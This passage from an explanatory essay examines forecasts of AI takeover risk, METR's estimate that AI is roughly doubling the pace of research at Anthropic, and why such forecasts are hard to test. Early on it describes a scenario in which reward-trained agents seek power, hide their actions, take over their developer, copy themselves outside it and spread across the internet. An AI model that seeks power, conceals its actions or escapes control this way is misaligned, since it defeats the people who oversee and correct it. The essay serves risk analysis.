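Christiano's three-year estimate was 15% and, two months later, 50%, but only the first figure allows for the possibility that governments or companies slow down, so the two can't be compared directly. The change in the one-year estimate is also less clear than it looks, because *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) turned a rough comparison into a single number, and 4% is already closer to 10% than to 1% in ratio terms. Christiano did sound more alarmed in November, and told the Toronto audience that the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming to people following the field closely.

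Christiano thinks companies may soon fully automate AI research, perhaps in several months or several years. The automated researchers could then improve themselves, and six months of this might bring more progress in algorithms than the field has made in nearly a decade. Training also rewards agents for getting high scores, which may teach them to seek power and hide what they have done. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) summarises the resulting scenario as a much larger version of the Hugging Face incident. In this scenario, a group of agents takes control of the company that made them, copies itself outside the company, and spreads through the internet's infrastructure.

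Christiano also expects stopping to become difficult before any of this happens. If a company's security is weak, someone may steal its most powerful model or the methods for making it, and could keep using them after the company pauses for safety. He therefore wants companies to halt work on better algorithms now, until they can protect their weights and research secrets. This is an unusually direct argument for stopping early, and it would hold even if the models never tried to escape.

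Commenters on the September statement noted that Christiano had softened his tone because of his role at OpenAI, so the role probably didn't lead him to exaggerate the warning. He wrote that the figures express personal belief and don't come from a model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

The best evidence on whether AI research is accelerating comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work in detail. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. Anthropic keeps an index that combines its models' scores on many benchmarks. This index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024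 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR's overall estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or near 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, even though AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

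Other reasonable ways of analysing the index give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Performance on benchmarks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to performance on messier work. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the central point.

Even a doubling in the speed of AI progress would shorten the preventive window considerably. If a set of control measures works for a range of model abilities that developers would once have taken two years to cross, it would last about 18 months at 1.3 times the old speed, one year at double the speed, and 8 months at triple. Constructing buildings, making chips and passing laws would still take as long as before, so a three-year security project would have to cope with models that people had expected to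 be six years away.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if models are improving twice as fast as before. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Models improve through more computing power and better algorithms, so if computing power is growing at its old rate, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so AI must be multiplying labour by the square of two to three, or roughly four to nine. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easier discoveries run out sooner.

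Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which fits this result, but people often misjudge how much a tool is helping them. The result also depends heavily on the starting point. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the same reasoning gives a multiple of about three before any adjustment. Cotra's further inference that compounding acceleration would naively bring superintelligence within a year also requires the trend to continue. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so this is one of the points outsiders can't check.

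METR agreed with Anthropic, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk. A company could therefore pass the point where it had planned to become more careful and realise it only months later.

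### How little anyone has tested these forecasts

In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues ran what is still the largest survey of AI researchers to cover loss of control, questioning 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences. Asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, the median respondent said 5%. Other respondents were asked how likely this was to happen because people couldn't control AI systems, and their median answer was 10%. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, which includes it, so the wording alone seems to have doubled the median answer. Neither question was about when people would lose the ability to stop a dangerous system.

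Forecasts of takeover also take a very long time to test. A year without one barely distinguishes a forecaster who put that year's risk at 4% from one who put it at 10%, since they gave a quiet year probabilities of 96% and 90%. Even if one forecaster gave a 1% chance of takeover within three years and another gave 50%, three quiet years would favour the first by only about two to one. If a takeover does happen, there may be nobody able to check the forecasts against it.

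Forecasts about the intermediate steps are more useful because people can check them sooner. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling of the pace, it contributes a factor of about 1.8, well above Greenblatt's range. At the low end of METR's estimates, it contributes a factor of about 1.24, which is within his range. Greenblatt was therefore probably too cautious, but METR's measurement is too uncertain to prove it.

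Forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress before. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected AI to reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median *superforecaster* (a forecaster with an excellent track record) expected it in 2035. AI systems did it in July 2025. That August, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) suggested that in under a decade AI agents might match human researchers on difficult projects that take months. According to Christiano, OpenAI was predicting by September 2026 that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months.

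Those examples all concern what AI can do, and people who underestimated it may still be right about how society will respond. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which has not happened, and that the spread of AI companions and the harm from flattering chatbots surprised most observers. People who do well on short-term questions may not be the best guides to the long term either. In the 2022 tournament, participants who did better on the questions settled so far were about as worried about extinction as the rest.
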